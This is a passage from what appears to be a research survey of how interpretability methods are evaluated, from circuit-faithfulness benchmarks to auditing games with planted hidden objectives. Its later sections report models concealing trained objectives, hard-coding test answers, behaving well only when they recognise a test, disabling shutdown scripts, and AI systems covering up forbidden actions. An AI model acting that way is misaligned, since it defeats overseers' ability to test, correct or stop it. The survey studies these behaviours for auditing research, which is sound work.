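CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's faithfulness is 0 with no edges, 1.2 with half of them and 1 with all of them. Joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.85 and a CMD of about 0.27. If a second method reaches exactly 1 with half the edges and stays there, its CPR is 0.75 and its CMD is 0.25. The first method has the better CPR because it exaggerates the model's behaviour. CMD penalises that exaggeration, so the second method has the better, lower CMD. The exaggeration can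 be large on real tasks. One standard method reaches a CPR of 3.20 for IOI on Gemma 2.

The next table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column shows how well each method ranks the edges of a known IOI circuit above other edges, in a small network that the team trained to contain that circuit. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
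|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Swap the activation on each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Estimate with gradients, replacing with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Estimate with gradients, replacing with counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| As above, averaging gradients over several inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| As above, averaging over several activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

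Gradient methods estimate the effect of every edge at once instead of testing each one separately. Two of these methods average gradients, an approach adapted from integrated gradients, which was originally a method for saliency maps. Mueller and colleagues judged the version that averages over inputs the best overall, taking CPR into account as well.

Testing every edge exactly often gave worse results than estimating each edge's effect. This may be because exact testing was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, or because edges have different effects together than alone.

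A method with a good CMD may not have found the edges the model uses. The method that replaced activations with averages was among the worse ones on CMD but among the better ones at finding the right edges in the known circuit. Exact testing had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but came last on the known circuit. This evidence is limited because the known circuit comes from only one small artificial network.

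### SAE latents and neurons as causal variables

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value of a proposed algorithm. For addition, the value might be the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so if a method has found the right place, copying the contents of that place from the second sum to the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect. The track also includes RAVEL, the test SAEBench adapted, which covers facts such as a city's country and continent.

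Here are average scores across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. This benchmark uses "neuron" more loosely than usual, to mean a single number in a model's internal vectors.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option, colour questions | Position of the right option, ARC | A city's continent | The carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 77 | 76 | 75 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 63 | 66 | 33 |
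| Selected principal components | 52 | 64 | 63 | 32 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 | 54 | 64 | 32 |
| The whole vector | 44 | 43 | 48 | 29 |

The first method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns its directions from the correct swaps, so its lead is expected. The comparison between latents and neurons is more informative because the same procedure selected both. The latents, which came from Gemma Scope, were no better than the neurons they were supposed to improve on. Mueller and colleagues note that this agrees with the poor results for SAEs in AxBench. Peng and colleagues' objection also applies here, since every task names the concept in advance.

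A low score can also mean that the algorithm is wrong. The carry results for Gemma 2 were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not have a carry variable. Gemma 2 processes numbers one digit at a time. Llama 3.1 does not, and the best method succeeded on it 65% of the time in the best layer.

### The shared task and later use

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding variables. One of the circuit teams included four of MIB's developers.

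That team scored each edge on many resamples of the data and discarded edges that helped on some resamples and hurt on others. It did especially well on CMD. Another team averaged the scores from several existing methods and did best on CPR. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. The gains on CMD could only be small, since older methods already scored 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI. On multiple choice with Llama 3.1, the first team scored 0.45, much worse than the best earlier method, which scored 0.09.

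On the second track, the new methods added non-linear functions to DAS. For Llama 3.1, they raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 84, and for its country from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warned that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method may "find" almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. Controls like the ones for probes could help detect this.

MIB's leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a study of variance, cites two of the entries. The search for a standard has continued, and Barez and colleagues have since proposed their own evaluation framework with five dimensions. Researchers also still use the original example, IOI in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because there was so much earlier work to compare with. The model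 got 79.7% of that paper's prompts right, compared with 92% in MIB, so two studies of "the IOI task" may not be studying quite the same task.

### Scores for attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which traced a model's steps on one prompt at a time instead of looking for a circuit that covers a whole task. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to imitate the model's MLP layers with millions of sparse features, each of which can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts.

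To study a particular prompt, researchers added the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes", so that the output matched the original model's exactly. These nodes mark the parts of the computation that the transcoder's features don't explain. The resulting attribution graph shows how the words of the prompt influence features, how features influence one another, and how they produce the answer.

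Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of errors. The completeness score, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness, is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from something other than errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that researchers can trace all the way from the output back to the prompt. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, 80% × 80% = 64% of the influence is traceable through two steps, but only 41% through four.

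On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from the length of the paths. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

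Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the steps the model takes. For a question about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, with features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works through this chain, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it, but that graph would still get the higher replacement score.

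They therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When they disturbed the real model and the graph's version of it in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They used the two scores to guide improvements to transcoders and to spot prompts that the method handles badly, and did not regard them as fundamental quantities to optimize.

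Neither score measures how well a graph explains the model's attention patterns. The method takes these patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In the decisive step of the IOI circuit, some heads turn other heads' attention away from "John". A graph for that sentence would omit this step, and the omission would not lower its scores.

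## Planted faults and hidden objectives as tests

When researchers compile a known circuit into a network, they can check an interpretability method against the network's full mechanism, but nobody would use such a network in practice. An easier option is to plant one known fault or habit in an otherwise ordinary model, such as recognizing birds by the sky behind them, and check whether the method reveals it. Researchers then have only that one fact to check the method against.

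### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM (also called BIM), has 100,000 images and pairs each of ten kinds of object equally often with each of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

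A dog should clearly matter more to the object network than to the scene network, although this does not reveal exactly how much it should matter to either. Yang and Kim took the average attribution that a method gives to the object's pixels for the object network and subtracted the average for the scene network. A method that gives the dog 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network scores 0.4, while one that gives it 0.6 for both scores zero, however sensible its maps look. GradCAM had the best score of the saliency methods. Guided Backprop's maps barely differed between the networks, much as in the randomization tests that Kim helped design a year earlier.

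Yang and Kim also looked for false positives by adjusting the pixels of a pasted dog until its presence hardly changed a network's output. Most methods still gave that part of the image a much higher attribution with the dog than without it in more than 80% of cases. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions, but the plain gradient had done poorly on the comparison between networks, so the ranking depended on the test. Yang and Kim argued only that a method that failed such an easy test would probably fail harder ones, not that a method that passed would work on natural photographs.

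### Four kinds of bug

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which attribution methods could reveal which mistakes in building a classifier. They created four bugs:

| Bug | How the researchers created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Emphasis on the background |
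| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | Little visible difference from maps made with correct labels |
| Lost weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones | No response to the higher layers in several methods, including Guided Backprop |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave a network a kind of picture it had not trained on | Sometimes a close resemblance to maps from a suitable network |

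The apparent success with backgrounds depends on what the researchers count as a correct map, even though the bug is known. When they compared the maps with an ideal one that marked the whole background and nothing else, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had similarity scores below 0.08, the worst of 15 methods. When they adjusted the ideal map for the parts of the background that each method highlighted when there was no animal, the same two methods scored highest, with 0.89 and 0.98.

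The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected models with wrong labels or lost weights, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. When participants saw maps from integrated gradients, its median rating was 3, the same as for a model with no bug. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

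These tests also assumed that the person debugging the model already suspected the right problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that attribution methods often confirm a model's suspected dependence on something irrelevant but are poor at revealing one that nobody expected.

### Finding trojans

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that interpretability should be judged as engineering, by whether it helps people do something useful with a network. Researchers often look at the images that activate a neuron and decide it detects, say, dogs, without testing that conclusion. Casper thought relying on intuition in this way favours methods that give neat accounts of simple mechanisms. It also encourages researchers to show their best examples, although safety work needs methods that are reliable in average or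 bad cases.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this into a benchmark. They trained an ImageNet classifier to contain 12 trojans, which are planted bugs that make a network output a particular wrong label when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar print. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to output "cicada".

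An unknown trigger probably won't appear in the images that a developer has available for testing. Most attribution methods therefore can't find it, because they only explain a network's output for an image someone already has. The researchers tested 16 of these methods on images that they knew contained the trigger patches, and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Most of the methods did not consistently outperform a simple edge detector.

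Feature synthesis methods don't need such images, because they generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each trojan, 100 people saw ten pictures from one method and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. They did slightly better when shown the pictures from all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

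Choosing from eight options is also much easier than naming a trigger unaided. The researchers warned that trojans may be easier to find than real bugs, because training tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. They also did not regard failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool was worthless, since the benchmark covered only 12 trojans and one style of question.

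*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that followed, with two challenges. The first was to beat the 49% record, which a team led by Yun did by improving one of the 2023 methods. The second was to name four secret object triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any means, without a list of options. Of five entries, two were right about all four triggers, two about three, and one about only the spoon.

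This is better evidence that interpretability tools can find an unknown fault than the multiple-choice scores are. But both perfect entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's entry, for instance, looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network's answer but not an ordinary ImageNet classifier's. Developers who want to find a fault that arose in normal training may have no clean network for comparison. Style triggers were still unsolved after the competition.

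### An auditing game

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and others at Anthropic applied the same idea to a language model. They trained it to have a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model that automatically grades answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified it.

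The teams could use several techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites the game as a success for SAEs because teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. But the game also introduced a method that needs no access to the model's internals, in which investigators have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The game shows that an audit can succeed, but with one model and four teams, it can't show how much each tool contributed.

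Repeating the game is hard because people who know the answer can't play again. Bricken and others soon replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer, but they kept the same test model. A fair comparison of tools also needed many models with different planted faults or hidden objectives.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 such models in *AuditBench* in February 2026. Most of the work used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of training it in with two ways of discouraging the model from confessing.

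The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Some tools were black-box, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Others were white-box, meaning that they read or changed its activations. Three of the black-box tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers at once. These were the average success rates that bear most on the comparison:

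| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | As above, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
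| Honesty steering | Adds a vector for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped only with some models. In the easiest group, the researchers had trained the models on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker method of discouraging confessions. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with the stronger method of discouraging confessions, the tools did about 3.5 points worse than chat alone. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations directly into words, gave little benefit on any group.

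SAEs did help in one case. A model in the easiest group was sceptical about regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, after seeing latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling, 15 with scaffolded text completion, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

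Tools often supplied evidence that the agents failed to use. For example, some of the models wrote code that contained the tests' expected answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering misled the agents by making models report faults they didn't have.

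The success rates measure a tool and an agent together, so a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do more with the same latents. The scaffolded tools also had an advantage, because a second model did much of the work of using them. Without that help, the black-box tools were no better than chat alone. AuditBench is good evidence that current white-box tools did not beat the best black-box ones for this agent, but weaker evidence that the activations contain nothing useful.

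### When a model's own explanation misleads

Some AuditBench models, such as those trained to flatter users, revealed their planted behavior in ordinary conversation. White-box tools should matter most when a model's answers don't reveal what an auditor needs to know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this directly by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using a planted rule.

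In one scenario, a model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on only one to four of them. Some models learned to give the true reason for their decisions, some a false one, and the rest none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

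| Information besides the ten decisions | No reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a newer gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it gave its true reason. When it didn't, only the gradient methods helped, by about three to five points. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores were higher for the facts that affected the decision, while the other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were in the text. Scores from SAE latents were no better than chance at identifying the facts in the rule.

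Even the gain from gradients is modest compared with one of the baselines. A simple program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It had the advantage of being given the form of the rule. Still, a better analysis of the same ten decisions could have supplied part of the information that the gradients added.

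### Are planted behaviours realistic?

All these tests assume that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a strong reason to doubt this. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by taking a finished model and training it further on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models made this way. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

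$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{trained}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation vector at token $j$ of text $x_n$, and $N$ is 10,000. When the researchers translated this average into words for a model trained to give risky financial advice, they got "stocks", "options" and "investments", which suggests that the extra training affected more than the planted behaviour. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

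A tool could therefore do well on planted behaviours by detecting a side effect of narrow training. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this side effect, although in some cases the model learned the planted behaviour less well.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by using seven training methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that the different versions showed each behaviour about equally often. The interpretability scores still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Adding the planted examples to the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might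 arise, often gave some of the lowest scores. Mixing in unrelated data was not a dependable remedy. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Zhong and colleagues defend *Pando* the same way Yang and Kim defended their images with pasted dogs, by arguing that a method that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. This argument would justify taking failures more seriously than successes.

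But planted behaviours are not always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training can also damage a model. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method and found that the originals had been noticeably worse at conversation. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, mostly for one tool, but they suggest that a tool can fail on a planted behaviour because the model is damaged, in which case the failure is weak evidence about how the tool would perform in real audits.

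Both groups would rather improve the planted models than give them up. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace want developers to check that a model still has its general abilities and writes naturally, and they also released models with faults that a medical system might plausibly acquire, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women.

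### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from ordinary models instead of planting it, and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, they showed Gemma 3 27B a short piece of code that defined a function with two parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrongly took these as the limits of the function's output. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

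Each experiment of this kind provides a question with a known answer. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted the answer as yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. They tested whether the predictions improved when the second model could also use activation oracles, SAEs or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

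None of the three tools helped, although all had been useful in earlier auditing games. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings. Their outputs usually included both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change, but almost never that one caused the other. Descriptions from natural-language autoencoders included a causal link for 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

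Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that current tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. But the study does not settle whether planted behaviours explain the earlier successes, because the task also changed. In an auditing game, a list of suspicious topics may be enough to guide the investigator. Here the second model started with the behaviour and the suspected cause, and had to judge whether they were connected. A direct test would keep the task, tools and kind of behaviour the same, and compare a planted behaviour with one acquired in ordinary training.

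## Which measures lasted and how they changed research priorities

Researchers still use most of the measures in this history, although someone has found a serious fault in every one of them.

| Measure | Year | What it scores | Released with it | Adoption | Known failure | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion scores | 2015, 2018 | Whether an attribution ranks influential inputs first | Test procedures, later part of toolkits | Most numerical comparisons of image attributions | Altered images are unfamiliar to the network | In use |
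| Network Dissection | 2017 | How many labelled concepts a layer's units match | Broden, a labelled image collection | First widely used count of interpretable units | Some labels change with the activation threshold | Confined to image models |
| Randomization tests | 2018 | Whether a saliency map depends on weights and labels | Test procedures | Routine check in recent papers | Noisy maps score well | In use, sometimes for ranking |
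| ROAR | 2018 | Whether a new network can learn without the top-ranked pixels | Test procedure | Studies up to 2025, some on text and graphs | Blurring a map usually improves its score | In use |
| Control tasks | 2019 | How much a probe could do by memorizing | Test procedure | A main metric in recent probing work | Activations contain word identity, which gives away the random tags | In use, often in a looser form |
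| ERASER | 2019 | Effect of deleting or isolating a rationale | Seven datasets with human rationales | Later studies reused its data and scores | A wrapper raises the scores without changing the explanations | Unsafe for comparing models |
| Human prediction tests | 2020 | Whether explanations help people predict a model or unit | A large set of people's answers (2023) | Several groups, with up to 1,150 participants | Easy trials overstate understanding | Partly automated |
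| Description scores | 2023 | Whether a description predicts a unit's activations | Descriptions of 307,200 neurons | Standard for SAE latents | Random networks can score as well as trained ones | In use, mostly in cheaper forms |
| Sparsity-fidelity frontier | 2023–2024 | Reconstruction at a given number of active latents | Collections of trained SAEs | Main evidence for new SAE designs in 2024 | Feature absorption improves it | In use alongside other tests |
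| SAEBench | 2024 | Eight properties of an SAE | Benchmark software | Comparisons of SAE designs | Two metrics did badly in a 2026 audit | Partly discredited |
| AxBench | 2025 | Detecting and steering towards concepts | Concepts and training examples | Several studies in 2026 | Poor labels put SAEs at a disadvantage | In use |
| Circuit faithfulness, MIB | 2022, 2025 | Whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour | Tasks and a leaderboard | A workshop competition | The score depends on the type of ablation | In use |
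| Auditing games, AuditBench | 2025, 2026 | Whether an investigator finds a planted behaviour | 56 models | Tests of new tools | Narrow training leaves unusual traces | In use |

### How often researchers used them

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted how often researchers used the older measures. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced a way of explaining a model, published at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third of these papers offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people. Only 23% of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so about one paper in twenty carried out what Doshi-Velez and Kim had called an application-grounded evaluation.

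The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. Nauta and colleagues also listed which papers used which automatic tests. Their lists cover 361 papers, because they include some that only applied or evaluated existing methods:

| Test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with what domain knowledge suggests it should be | 62 |
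| Measure the explanation's size | 39 |
| Delete or add inputs one after another | 31 |
| Use artificial data with a known answer | 18 |
| Randomize the model's weights | 5 |
| Randomize the training labels | 3 |

The most popular test therefore measured plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against confusing with faithfulness.

The counts for randomization are probably too low. The tests were only introduced in 2018, and Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where authors often put routine checks. They also searched for titles with a form of "explain" or "interpret", so they would have missed *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* itself.

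They hoped that developers would build such metrics into training, so that a model could become more accurate and more interpretable at once. That would make Goodhart's law a more serious problem. Hsia and colleagues designed their wrapper for the ERASER scores by hand, but a model trained to raise those scores might learn a similar trick without anyone intending it.

There is less evidence that researchers have adopted the newer benchmarks. Only a few teams entered the 2025 competition based on MIB, and the entrants included some of MIB's own developers.

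### Refuted measures and neglected ones

Researchers have usually kept using measures after they were criticized. They still applied ROAR in 2025, seven years after its publication, and they kept reporting loss recovered despite the complaint that it makes SAEs look much better than they are.

Two pairs of scores have come closest to being refuted. Hsia and colleagues gamed ERASER's two deletion scores, and the SCR and TPP metrics in SAEBench did badly in Chanin's audit. Both objections are to particular uses. The deletion scores can still compare attribution methods on a model that nobody has manipulated, and SCR looked reasonable when researchers removed only a few latents. Chanin published the audit in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether people will stop using SCR and TPP.

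Network Dissection became less common for a different reason. It needs images with a label for every pixel, and the text that a language model reads has no direct equivalent, so researchers who turned to language models needed another way to label units. Critics found that the method's threshold affected some labels, but they did not show that its counts were meaningless. Barez and colleagues write that probing work on reading linguistic properties from activations flourished between 2016 and 2019. Cost also led researchers to automate some of the experiments with people and to replace OpenAI's simulation score with cheaper tests.

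Researchers have reused the ideas behind these measures more widely than the original formulas. They first randomized weights to test saliency maps and later did the same to test SAEs. They first ablated squares of an image, and later words, attention heads and single connections. Counting only the papers that use the 2018 version of a test therefore understates its influence. But later versions can omit the original's safeguards, as the looser versions of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks did.

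### DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given the most detailed account of how its choice of measure affected its research. On 1 December 2025, eight of its members published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped aiming for a nearly complete explanation of how a network works, and now chose problems they thought would help make advanced AI safe.

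The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find an interpretable way to represent any activation. It compared designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The researchers later thought they had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster with a different measure. They had reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but they couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for what an SAE could do. Zero error would have been a wonderful result, but nobody expected to reach it.

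Nanda, who leads the team, called the reconstruction scores "pretty mediocre metrics" in a talk from the following day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. By his account, the team began to ask what they could do with an SAE instead of whether they were on the way to fully decomposing the model.

One team now measures its progress with what it calls proxy tasks. The team first picks a real goal, such as making sure that future models do not behave well only because they think someone is testing them. Since nobody can experiment on future models, the team then looks for an objective task on a current model that should track this goal. Success on a good task would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this standard because the team could not name a goal that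 lower error clearly served.

One proxy task was using probes to detect harmful intent, where SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that SAEs were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset and a simpler method work better when the concept to study is already known. They doubted they could have confidently reached this conclusion from reconstruction scores.

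This is good evidence that measurement affected the team's priorities, though it is a retrospective account by the people who made the decision. Their other reasons were that AI had advanced quickly, which made new problems available for study, and that the field's most useful results had come from partial understanding. The team's earlier work was still useful, because without its Gemma Scope SAEs the unfavourable comparisons on 113 datasets and in AxBench would have been much harder to run.

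### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

The team's main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in staged situations and record whether it misbehaves. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

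Researchers led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with those on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". They treated the difference as a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations and reran the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The alignment test had itself stopped working as a measure, and a simple intervention on the model's internals partly repaired it. The intervention used a method close to difference of means, one of the simple baselines in AxBench. SAEs did no better here, though many people had hoped that years of work on them would yield cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

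The 8% figure is not a true rate of misalignment, however. The DeepMind team noted that the subtracted vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. They thought this was unlikely but important to check, and they also considered current alignment tests highly contrived. The experiment is still strong evidence that the original 0% was unreliable.

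In another of the team's examples, the researchers did not look inside the model at all. They had put Gemini 2.5 Pro to work on a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not satisfy together. Once they stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even then.)

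*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying such simple methods first and developing new ones only when those fail. The team accepted that much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, but thought the label unimportant. The choice affects how to measure progress in the field, because if reading a model's written reasoning counts as success, a solved task is no longer evidence that anyone can explain the model's activations.

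### Anthropic's priorities in 2026

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team had concentrated on breaking models into parts. It now puts more effort into finding misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

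Anthropic's reasons are that developers now need to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will change a model. Reading what a model writes may also become less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more reasoning happens only in the activations, tools that read activations become more valuable.

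The third reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. Anthropic's team has spent considerable time on such investigations.

These reasons would apply even if SAEs had performed best in every comparison, so they do not suggest that the update was a delayed response to the poor results for SAEs in 2025. Anthropic also continues to develop SAEs. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

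### How researchers score newer tools

Newer tools still come with numerical scores, but their developers increasingly choose tasks where the answer matters for understanding or auditing a model. One example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 to show which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For a given layer, the J-lens averages these tables over a large number $N$ of token positions:

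$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

Some positions have very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. They sort a layer's activations into clusters, fit a separate table $J_k$ to each cluster $k$, and combine them with learned weights $w_k$:

$$J^{++} = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

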